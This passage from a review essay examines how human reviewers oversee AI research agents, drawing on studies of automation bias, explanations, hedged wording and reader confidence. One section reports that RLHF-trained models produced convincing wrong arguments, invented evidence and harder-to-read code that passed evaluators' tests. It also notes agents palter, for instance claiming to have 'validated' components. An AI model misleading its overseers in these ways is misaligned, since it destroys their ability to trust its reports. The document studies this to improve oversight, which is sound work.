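Unlike cockpit aids, language models give their advice in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested the idea directly.

### Missing more errors when errors are rare

People can also miss errors because errors are rare, even when no machine is advising them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that much of it arises because observers require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, so they miss more targets and raise fewer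 false alarms.

The number of missed tools fell even though the miss rate rose. In 1,000 images, a miss rate of 7 per cent at the high prevalence means 35 missed tools out of 500, and a rate of 30 per cent at the low prevalence means 3 out of 10. Similarly, a reviewer who checks N mechanism claims accepts pfN wrong ones, where p is the agents' error rate and f is the share of wrong claims the reviewer accepts. As agents improve, p falls, but f may rise because the reviewer is less watchful.

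In the invented example below, two reviewers each judge 200 claims a month while the agents' error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent. Both reviewers become less careful, A slowly and B quickly.

| Wrong claims (of 200) | A: false-acceptance rate | A: wrong claims accepted | B: false-acceptance rate | B: wrong claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 12 | 30% | 12 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 70% | 14 |
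| 10 | 80% | 8 | 90% | 9 |

When the agents' error rate halves, the reviewer accepts fewer wrong claims only if their false-acceptance rate less than doubles. Reviewer B's rate rises from 30 to 70 per cent in the first step, so B accepts more errors from a better agent. B's rate can't double again in the second step because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Any reviewer who already accepts more than half of the wrong claims has the same limit, so only fairly careful reviewers can accept more errors as agents improve, and only for a time.

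That conclusion depends on the number of claims staying the same. If better agents lead a laboratory to produce twice as many reports, reviewer A has 400 claims to review. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 20 of them are wrong. A accepts 80 per cent of those, or 16, which is more than the 12 accepted at the start, even though the error rate is a quarter of what it was.

Nobody seems to have measured how the share of false mechanism claims that reviewers accept changes as errors become rarer. In the luggage experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold while the prevalence of targets fell fiftyfold. If reviewers' miss rate rose similarly, they would accept fewer errors in total as agents improved. But people in that experiment had to look at every image, whereas a reviewer can stop checking altogether.

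### Whether it is rational to check less

Checking a reliable system less often may be a sensible use of time. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort and benefits of thinking for themselves against those of relying on the AI, and that overreliance often results from this choice rather than from an unavoidable flaw in human cognition. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money at stake all affected how much they overrelied. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar calculation, in which people consider how likely the model is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and how serious a mistake would be. Someone with little time or attention to spare may therefore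 accept an answer without checking it.

The calculation for a single claim is short. Let p be the chance that the claim is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the time lost by accepting a wrong claim, and c the time a check takes. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes one hour and finds 80 per cent of errors, and building on a wrong claim wastes ten hours of the reviewer's time. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 12.5 per cent of claims are wrong. With 200 claims and an error rate of 14 per cent, the reviewer should check everything. That takes 200 hours and misses 5.6 wrong claims on average, which waste another 56 hours. If the error rate drops to 10 per cent, the reviewer should stop checking, because accepting all 20 wrong claims wastes 200 hours, while checking would take up 240 hours in total. The reviewer's decision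 is sensible in both cases, but they accept more than three times as many errors after the agent improves.

The answer changes if wrong claims also waste other people's time. If each accepted error wastes ten hours of the reviewer's time and 30 hours of other researchers' time, then at an error rate of 10 per cent, a reviewer who stops checking wastes 800 hours in total, while checking every claim would have taken 360. A reviewer who counts only their own time will check too little in this case, even if their thinking is unbiased.

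The experiments do not clearly show whether people checked less out of bias or because checking was rarely worth the effort. An aided student in Skitka's first study who followed every instruction without looking at the gauges would have been right 88 times out of 94. The students took part for course credit, so an error had almost no consequences for them. But they also gained little by neglecting the gauges. The aided students tracked the target no better than the unaided ones and reported just as much effort, which is hard to explain if they were deliberately saving attention for something more useful. The doctors had more reason to care about being right, though their cases were fictitious too.

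### What carries over to interpretability reports

Parasuraman and Manzey identified competition for attention as the main condition for complacency. This competition is normal in research, where people usually delegate experiments to agents so they can work on something else. Checking also takes much more work than it did in the simulator, where a student could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge. A researcher may have to read the code, rerun it and design a control the agent left out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to confirm independently.

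The closest evidence from a research setting is Passi and Singh's (2026) fieldwork in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed that the result came from a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice, but they did not measure this effect. They also point out that an agent improvises steps as it works, and the final result may not reveal them. A reader who sees only that result has no warning to respond to, and this is the situation that produces errors of omission.

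Interpretability is safer than the cockpit in some ways. A researcher has no ten-second limit and can return to a report weeks later. Current agents are also wrong too often to justify complacency. When Khan and colleagues tested four language models on small networks where they knew the correct answers, the best model gave the wrong role label to 21 per cent of components, compared with 6 per cent of wrong instructions in the flight task.

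But readers can only react to that error rate if they know it, and it is harder to know in interpretability. In the flight task, every wrong instruction conflicted with an accurate gauge. A wrong claim about a mechanism often produces no such visible conflict, since GPT-2 small still completes the sentence with "Mary" whatever a researcher believes about head 9.9. The agent's good record may therefore consist largely of untested claims, and it can seem to improve as people test fewer of them. Suppose 20 of 200 claims are wrong, and a reviewer checks 50 of the 200 at random with an 80 per cent chance of finding each error among them. They will find four errors on average. Dividing by the 50 claims they checked gives an error rate of 8 per cent, close to the true 10 per cent. If they only remember four mistakes in 200 claims, the agent seems to be wrong 2 per cent of the time, and they have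 a reason to check even fewer claims next month.

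## How a written explanation changes what people accept

When a researcher reads an agent's report closely, the report's argument may help them catch an error, because a bad reason is sometimes easier to spot than a bad conclusion. The argument may also make a wrong claim sound right. Experimenters have tested both possibilities on exam questions, puzzles and fact-checks, where they know the correct answers, and their results conflict.

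Comparing the share of correct answers people accept (t) with the share of wrong answers they accept (f) shows whether an explanation persuades people or helps them judge. An explanation that only persuades raises both rates by about the same amount, so the gap between them, t − f, stays roughly unchanged. An explanation that helps people judge widens the gap. When half of the answers are wrong, the share of correct verdicts is 50 per cent plus half the gap. A gap of 20 points therefore means 60 per cent correct, while someone who accepts everything has no gap and gets 50 per cent. In the invented comparison of a plain and a smoother report, the gap fell from 30 points to 15.

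### One exam answer presented in five ways

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment using problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They chose high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Participants earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

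The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the problem and R1's answer, with no explanation
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a short summary of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, for which another model, DeepSeek V3, had to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was
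- the answer and a two-sided explanation, for which DeepSeek V3 had to give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

| | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Gap (t − f) | False trust | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 57.5% |
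| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their table supports a weaker conclusion. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, although they claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so the gap between the two was as wide as with two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations also widened the gap, because they persuaded people to accept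 right answers more often than wrong ones.

Two-sided explanations stood out in one respect. With them, people accepted about 7 points fewer wrong answers than with the bare answer and 11 fewer than with a one-sided explanation. This matters more when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than missing a right one, as Khan and colleagues assumed when they scored mechanism claims.

The significance tests in the appendix compare every other condition with the two-sided one, adjusting for some people accepting more than others and some problems being harder. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017). They were 1.39 times as high with the bare answer, which could easily be chance (p = 0.156). Two-sided explanations also led to more correct verdicts than the bare answer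 did (p = 0.032). The first and third of these results are the only significant ones among 12 tests of people's verdicts, and the appendix mentions no correction for multiple tests.

The researchers did not report a test of ordinary, one-sided explanations against the bare answer, which would show whether such explanations make people accept more wrong answers. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the true effect of a one-sided explanation between 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted and 18 points more. So the study gives some evidence that two-sided explanations are safer than one-sided ones, but it is too small to show that one-sided explanations are worse than none.

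An example in the appendix suggests why the second side might help. R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer contained only mistakes that someone could make, such as a wrong sign that would have led to option B, and none that R1 had made. A reader who noticed this had a reason to accept the answer. If the answer had been wrong, the case against it might have named the actual error. Palod and colleagues did not analyse the texts in this way, so this is only a possible explanation.

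The second side of a two-sided explanation may also do harm, since objections to a correct answer could unsettle someone who was right to begin with. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who might have solved it with more time gave 64.0 per cent correct verdicts with a two-sided explanation and 47.4 per cent with the bare answer. Those who said they knew the answer immediately gave 61.5 per cent with a two-sided explanation and 80.0 per cent with the bare answer. The second comparison probably rests on few answers, since the researchers had picked problems that most participants could not solve.

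### Explanations that people found helpful

After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse people were at detecting wrong answers. Their percentages are enough to work out the underlying counts, which show where this holds.

| | Share of explanations that people found helpful | Wrong answers accepted: helpful | Wrong answers accepted: unhelpful | Right answers accepted: helpful | Right answers accepted: unhelpful |
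|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 43 of 51 | 11 of 49 | 55 of 62 | 20 of 38 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 44 of 62 | 7 of 38 | 55 of 66 | 11 of 34 |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 49 of 82 | 9 of 18 | 66 of 84 | 8 of 16 |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 30 of 66 | 15 of 30 | 53 of 73 | 12 of 23 |

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 84 per cent of the wrong answers and 89 per cent of the right ones, so they barely distinguished between them. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 22 and 53 per cent. Summaries showed the same pattern more weakly. By contrast, people who found one-sided or two-sided explanations helpful judged better than people who did not.

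Participants gave the rating after their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an answer may be reluctant to call its explanation helpful. The ratings therefore don't show that a helpful explanation caused people to accept the answer. They do suggest that feeling able to follow the reasoning is a poor sign that the conclusion is right, at least for a reader who can't solve the problem.

### Results that point in different directions

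Earlier research had found that explanations can mislead. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, with 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions correct. All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT.

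In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging beer reviews alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence they reached 89 per cent, and with a highlighted explanation added, 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain in any of the three tasks, but their effect depended on whether the AI was right. Explanations of the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when it was. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT but raised it by 5 per cent on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could have caught the AI's mistakes about books without help.

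Chenglei Si and colleagues reported in 2024 that people checking facts relied too much on a language model's explanations when the explanations were wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance but did not significantly outperform a search engine. A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues used general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

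The best evidence on the other side comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten difficult LSAT questions each, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. All four groups saw the AI's answers, and three also saw something else.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
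|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations made better use of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group whose accuracy exceeded the AI's own 60 per cent. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper gives the same test statistic (22.30) for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. But the 24-point difference in accuracy is large, and the pairwise tests support it.

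The prompt probably matters here. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each of the four answer options related to the argument in the question, so their participants could compare the options, which a defence of one answer does not allow. The expert-written explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues. One member of that team condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then made up a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same tone. If participants saw only the argument for the AI's choice, then whenever the AI was wrong, they read an argument written to make its answer sound plausible.

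In a separate experiment by the same team, 100 students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. The language model explained only its top choice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw this explanation found the right answer in 16.2 per cent of cases, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw probabilities, though the differences between the groups could be chance (p = 0.055). This experiment also differed from the LSAT study in the model, the subject and the quality of the explanations, so defending one option rather than discussing all of them may not explain the results.

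### Whether the explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is correct, which fits most of these results. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system only states that a maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than finding the path.

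When an AI judges a film review, highlighted words may show that it based its verdict on "the special effects wowed me", but a reader who checks only those words won't learn that the review ends in disappointment. The AI can have a credible reason for a wrong answer. If it has a bad reason for a right answer, a reader who notices may wrongly reject the answer, or must at least solve the problem from scratch.

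To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 cases, 21 showed no such improvement, and in three a similar improvement appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves and already had access to the results.

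A variation on the maze helps to explain the LSAT study. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. Showing the path to the recommended exit is not enough, because a person would have to find the other two paths to compare them. Fok and Weld predicted that showing only that path would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The LSAT also asks for the best of several answers. An argument for one option is like the single path, and ChatGPT-5's comments on every option are like the three paths.

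The exam study also fits, although Palod and colleagues meant to prevent checking. The one-sided explanation of the integral was a complete derivation, and a patient high-school graduate could have followed parts of it line by line. A derivation of a wrong answer must contain an error, so traces and explanations may have made checking a little easier. That would explain why the gap between the two acceptance rates widened without becoming large.

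Evidence that people can inspect also makes checking easier, but a written explanation may draw their attention away from it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to judge eight AI fact-checks each. Participants could always click to open two source documents. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right, but they used them less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

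The design of that experiment pushed people towards relying on the AI. In early trials, participants read the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict. The researchers then stopped asking whether the claim was true and instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. People may prefer to read the evidence when it is short and they have enough time. A researcher with several agent reports to get through is more like the participants under the time limit, and a folder of code takes much longer to read than two documents.

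### Checking a mechanism claim from the text

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions. They exclude the use of explanations to audit or debug a model, where they expect explanations to be more useful, so applying the argument to interpretability takes some care. A claim about a mechanism is itself an explanation of a neural network, but here we can treat the claim as the AI's answer and the text around it as the explanation. The text helps the reader decide whether to accept the claim if it makes the claim easier to check.

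Reports by research agents from the earlier examples show how far a reader can get without opening the code.

| What the agent wrote | What a reader can check in the text | What needs the code or a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence "strongly supports" the Mary-and-John circuit | The circuit's score of −4.2 per cent contradicts the verdict | Whether the score itself is correct |
| A head computes the running fraction and attends more to positions with an x | Extra weight on the x would make the fraction too high | How the head really attends |
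| Ablating a circuit shows that it matters | The effect was only 0.73 times that of removing random components | Whether the random components were a fair comparison |
| The acronym circuit's scores have a correlation of 0.66 | Nothing, unless the agent states how many examples it used | A new run from the plan with all the data, which gave 0.72 |
| The agent validated each component | Whether the agent names the intervention | Whether the code intervened on the model or only looked up a list |

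A reader can do the checks in the middle column in a few minutes, and some need only arithmetic. They mostly test whether the reported numbers support the mechanism. However detailed the text is, a reader cannot tell from it whether the agent ran the experiment or whether the numbers came from it, because an invented result can also include a plausible sample size and control.

A contradiction in a report's text is therefore enough to reject the agent's argument, but a consistent text leaves open whether the claim is true. The maze check is one-sided in the opposite direction, because a valid path proves that the maze has a way out and an invalid path leaves the question open. A claim can also be true when the argument for it fails. Most of the untested role labels from Khan and colleagues' agent were correct, so a reader who rejects every badly argued claim will reject correct findings too.

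The rule from the previous section, that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds c, shows how good and bad explanations affect a reader's decision. In the earlier example, a check took one hour and found 80 per cent of errors, and each wrong claim led to ten lost hours, so checking was worthwhile if more than 12.5 per cent of claims were wrong. Suppose the report comes with a script that repeats the central ablation in 15 minutes and catches the same share of errors. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 3.1 per cent of claims are wrong.

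A persuasive paragraph doesn't make a claim any quicker to check, but it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong. If 20 per cent of an agent's claims are wrong but its prose leads the reader to guess 10 per cent, the reader will stop checking. Each claim then wastes two hours on average, compared with 1.4 hours if the reader had checked it. The report has led the reader to a worse decision, even though it contains no statement they would recognise as misleading.

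An explanation is called "faithful" if it reflects what a model really computed. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which means that people find the explanation understandable, and from utility, which means that it helps them reach a goal. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether a person can check the answer. Similarly, a mathematician may find a theorem by intuition and publish a proof unrelated to how they found it, without making the proof any worse.

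Readers can check some parts of an interpretability report without trusting its account of how the results were found. Haklay and colleagues' agent may have remembered the published Mary-and-John circuit instead of discovering it, but this wouldn't matter to a reader who could verify each head's role independently. However, a sentence such as "we ablated the head and the margin fell" is a claim about what the agent did, and if it is false, the evidence does not exist. A reader who can't rerun the experiment depends entirely on such sentences and can't check them from the text.

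### The feeling of having understood

People who accept a wrong claim may still know that they have only a vague idea of how the mechanism works. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argue that scientists who use AI tools can also fall for "illusions of understanding", believing they understand more about the world than they do. The idea builds on older psychology, including a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. The ratings fell after people had to write out how the devices worked.

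Messeri and Crockett's article is an argument about science in general and includes no experiment, but parts of the studies above bear on it. In the exam study, people found the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer most often, at 83.0 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for the actual reasoning traces. DeepSeek V3 had written the one-sided explanations from only the question and R1's answer, so they could not have described how R1 got there except by coincidence. Some participants may have understood the question more loosely, as asking whether the text made the answer clearer. If they took it literally, many of them felt that they understood a process about which they had learned nothing.

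The LSAT researchers also looked at confidence directly. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

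The AI's answer made people more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence by a fifth of a point on a five-point scale (p = 0.010), with no detected gain in accuracy, though the study had so few participants that it could have missed a small one. Confidence in an answer also differs from believing that one understands it. Still, this result is closer to what Messeri and Crockett describe than a simple increase in acceptance is.

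Readers' sense of understanding can also match their accuracy. In the LSAT study, the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations rated their understanding highest, at 4.40 out of 5, and were also the most accurate. Palod and colleagues similarly found that people who called two-sided explanations helpful judged better than those who did not. A sense of understanding may be more trustworthy when the text gives readers something to compare or check.

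Predicting what an intervention will do tests whether someone understands a mechanism claim, much as explaining how a zip works tests whether they understand a zip. Someone who understands that head 9.9 copies the name Mary should be able to predict that pasting in its output from a sentence about Susan will make "Susan" more likely, and to say which results would count against the claim. A reader who has only learned the phrase "name mover" may feel just as well informed but have no idea what to expect from the intervention.

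## The effect of confident wording and clean diagrams

A reader who cannot say what a mechanism claim predicts may judge it by how sure the report sounds and how orderly it looks. An agent can change both without running another experiment. It could summarize the same ablation result as "head 9.9 copies the name Mary" or "head 9.9 may copy the name Mary in the sentences we tried". It could draw the circuit as five labelled boxes or as a tangled graph of 200 nodes. Readers are right to pay attention to wording if the writer has matched it to the evidence. Otherwise, a confident sentence can make them more likely to accept a claim, whether or not it is right.

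### How sure the text sounds

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 American adults to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. In the first experiment, 122 of them read answers to exam and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the explanations the models gave by default. The models answered 50 to 63 per cent of the chosen questions correctly. On the exam questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

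The participants also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, their estimates were higher for the right one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' default explanations did not convey it.

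In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, typically 64 to 115 words, a short version of 24 to 34 words, and a bare statement of about nine words that gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. Another 179 people rated these, and their confidence rose with both the stated certainty and the length. The extra words did not help them judge whether an answer was right. They gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations, compared with 57 per cent with bare statements.

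The test does not fully isolate the effect of wording, because the instruction to sound unsure also changed the reasoning. In the unsure answer to a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the model wrote that the carts might then move in different directions, which is impossible. Some readers may have lost confidence because of the bad physics rather than the wording. The nine-word versions avoid this problem, but the main statistical tests combine all three lengths.

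Steyvers and colleagues also analyzed just the trials where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people's estimates followed the models' real accuracy more closely. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. A researcher who doubts a claim about a mechanism, however, can rerun the experiment.

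*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with each of several dozen phrases. The rate was 0 per cent for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent for the neutral "I would answer it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The figures rise in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little. If neutral wording has the same effect in reports, readers will treat a plain sentence about an attention head's function as fairly confident, even though the agent may not have assessed how certain the claim was.

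*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wording by giving 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text was identical.

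| | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Saw AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

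Across all eight questions, people who saw first-person hedges were right 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for people who never saw a hedge. People who saw impersonal hedges were right 67.9 per cent of the time, a gain that could be due to chance. Hedges also led some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, 34.1 per cent reported doing their own internet search after a hedged answer and 23.0 per cent after an unhedged one. But people who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2 per cent.

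The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about which answers to doubt. The hedges helped because so many answers were wrong that relying less on all of them was an improvement. With a better system, the same hedges could do harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mechanism claims, of which 100 are wrong, and hedges every one. If the first-person hedge had the same effect as in the table, readers would reject about 8 more wrong claims and 27 more right ones. The two numbers would be equal if about 26 per cent of claims were wrong, though that figure is rough because the breakdown by right and wrong answers was an exploratory analysis. Hedging everything is therefore a poor substitute for hedging the claims with weak evidence.

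Hedging only some of a report's claims may also make the others look stronger. In both hedging groups, people accepted unhedged right answers slightly more often than people who saw no hedges. They did not accept unhedged wrong answers more often, and the differences are small. In Haklay and colleagues' account of head 9.9, the agent used the same confident tone for its measurements and for its speculation about evolution, so its tone did not help readers decide which to check.

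### Training a model to win approval

Developers have often trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook an error, a convincing wrong answer gets as high a rating as a right one, so training can reward whatever makes errors hard to see.

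The best-known test of this is two years old and used small models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. They used two kinds of reward for the story task, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

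Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about a story, with the story in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students who could program judged programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The acceptance rates below cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

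| Task and reward | Change in share of outputs that people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely made the models more accurate, and the evaluators spent no less time on their evaluations. They used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540).

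In answers about the stories, the model before RLHF sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about the costs of academic publishing because of its statistics. RLHF also made the model's programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators gave up following the logic and wrote tests instead, and the wrong programs passed all of them. Confusing code misled people more than clear code did in that task, so fluency is only one way an output can persuade.

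Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later checked the code and argued that the training setup had caused much of the effect. During training, the software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) to a few hundred. In 86 to 88 per cent of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. Under these conditions, the model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues retrained the model, it gave the same letter as its answer about 98 per cent of the time.

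They then repeated one of the three setups, the one with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original study it stayed near 50. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, or correct and rerun the other two setups. According to them, the first author of the original study replied that the judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, though those judges had other aids.

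The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It doesn't undermine the measurements of what people accepted, because the evaluators had the whole story and still approved far more wrong answers. The flaw also resembles a realistic situation in which a rater reads an agent's report without its code and data, much as the reward model never saw the story. If a developer trained a research agent on such ratings, a convincing account of a circuit would earn a good rating whether or not the experiments supported it. None of these studies tested that on research reports.

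More recent evidence shows a change in models' language, but not in what readers believe. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating after RLHF. On the Marketplace test questions, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading with true statements. An agent that reports it "validated" a component after checking only that the component was on a list is paltering, whether or not it intends to mislead.

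### Length and references that hide errors

Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models can imitate experts by using citations, clear structure and assertive phrasing, so that people mistake polish for reliability. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked for this in a small study at the University of Aveiro. Three evaluators scored anonymised answers from four chatbots to a total of 23 questions over three rounds. The questions in the last round were about things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education.

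The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long reference lists, even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or missing. On a question about bus passengers' rights when a trip is late, Gemini's answer was 1,551 words long and LeChat's was 386, and the evaluators did not always object to the weak sources in Gemini's answer. When asked about the charter, Gemini correctly replied that it did not exist but then listed changes that the researchers considered speculative, and none of the evaluators reported a problem.

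This study comes closest to showing that fluency masks errors in documents with several claims, but its evidence is weak. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and nobody varied the fluency of an answer while keeping its content the same. The researchers inferred from scores and comments that fluent language caused the oversights, but length could also explain them, since long answers contain more to check.

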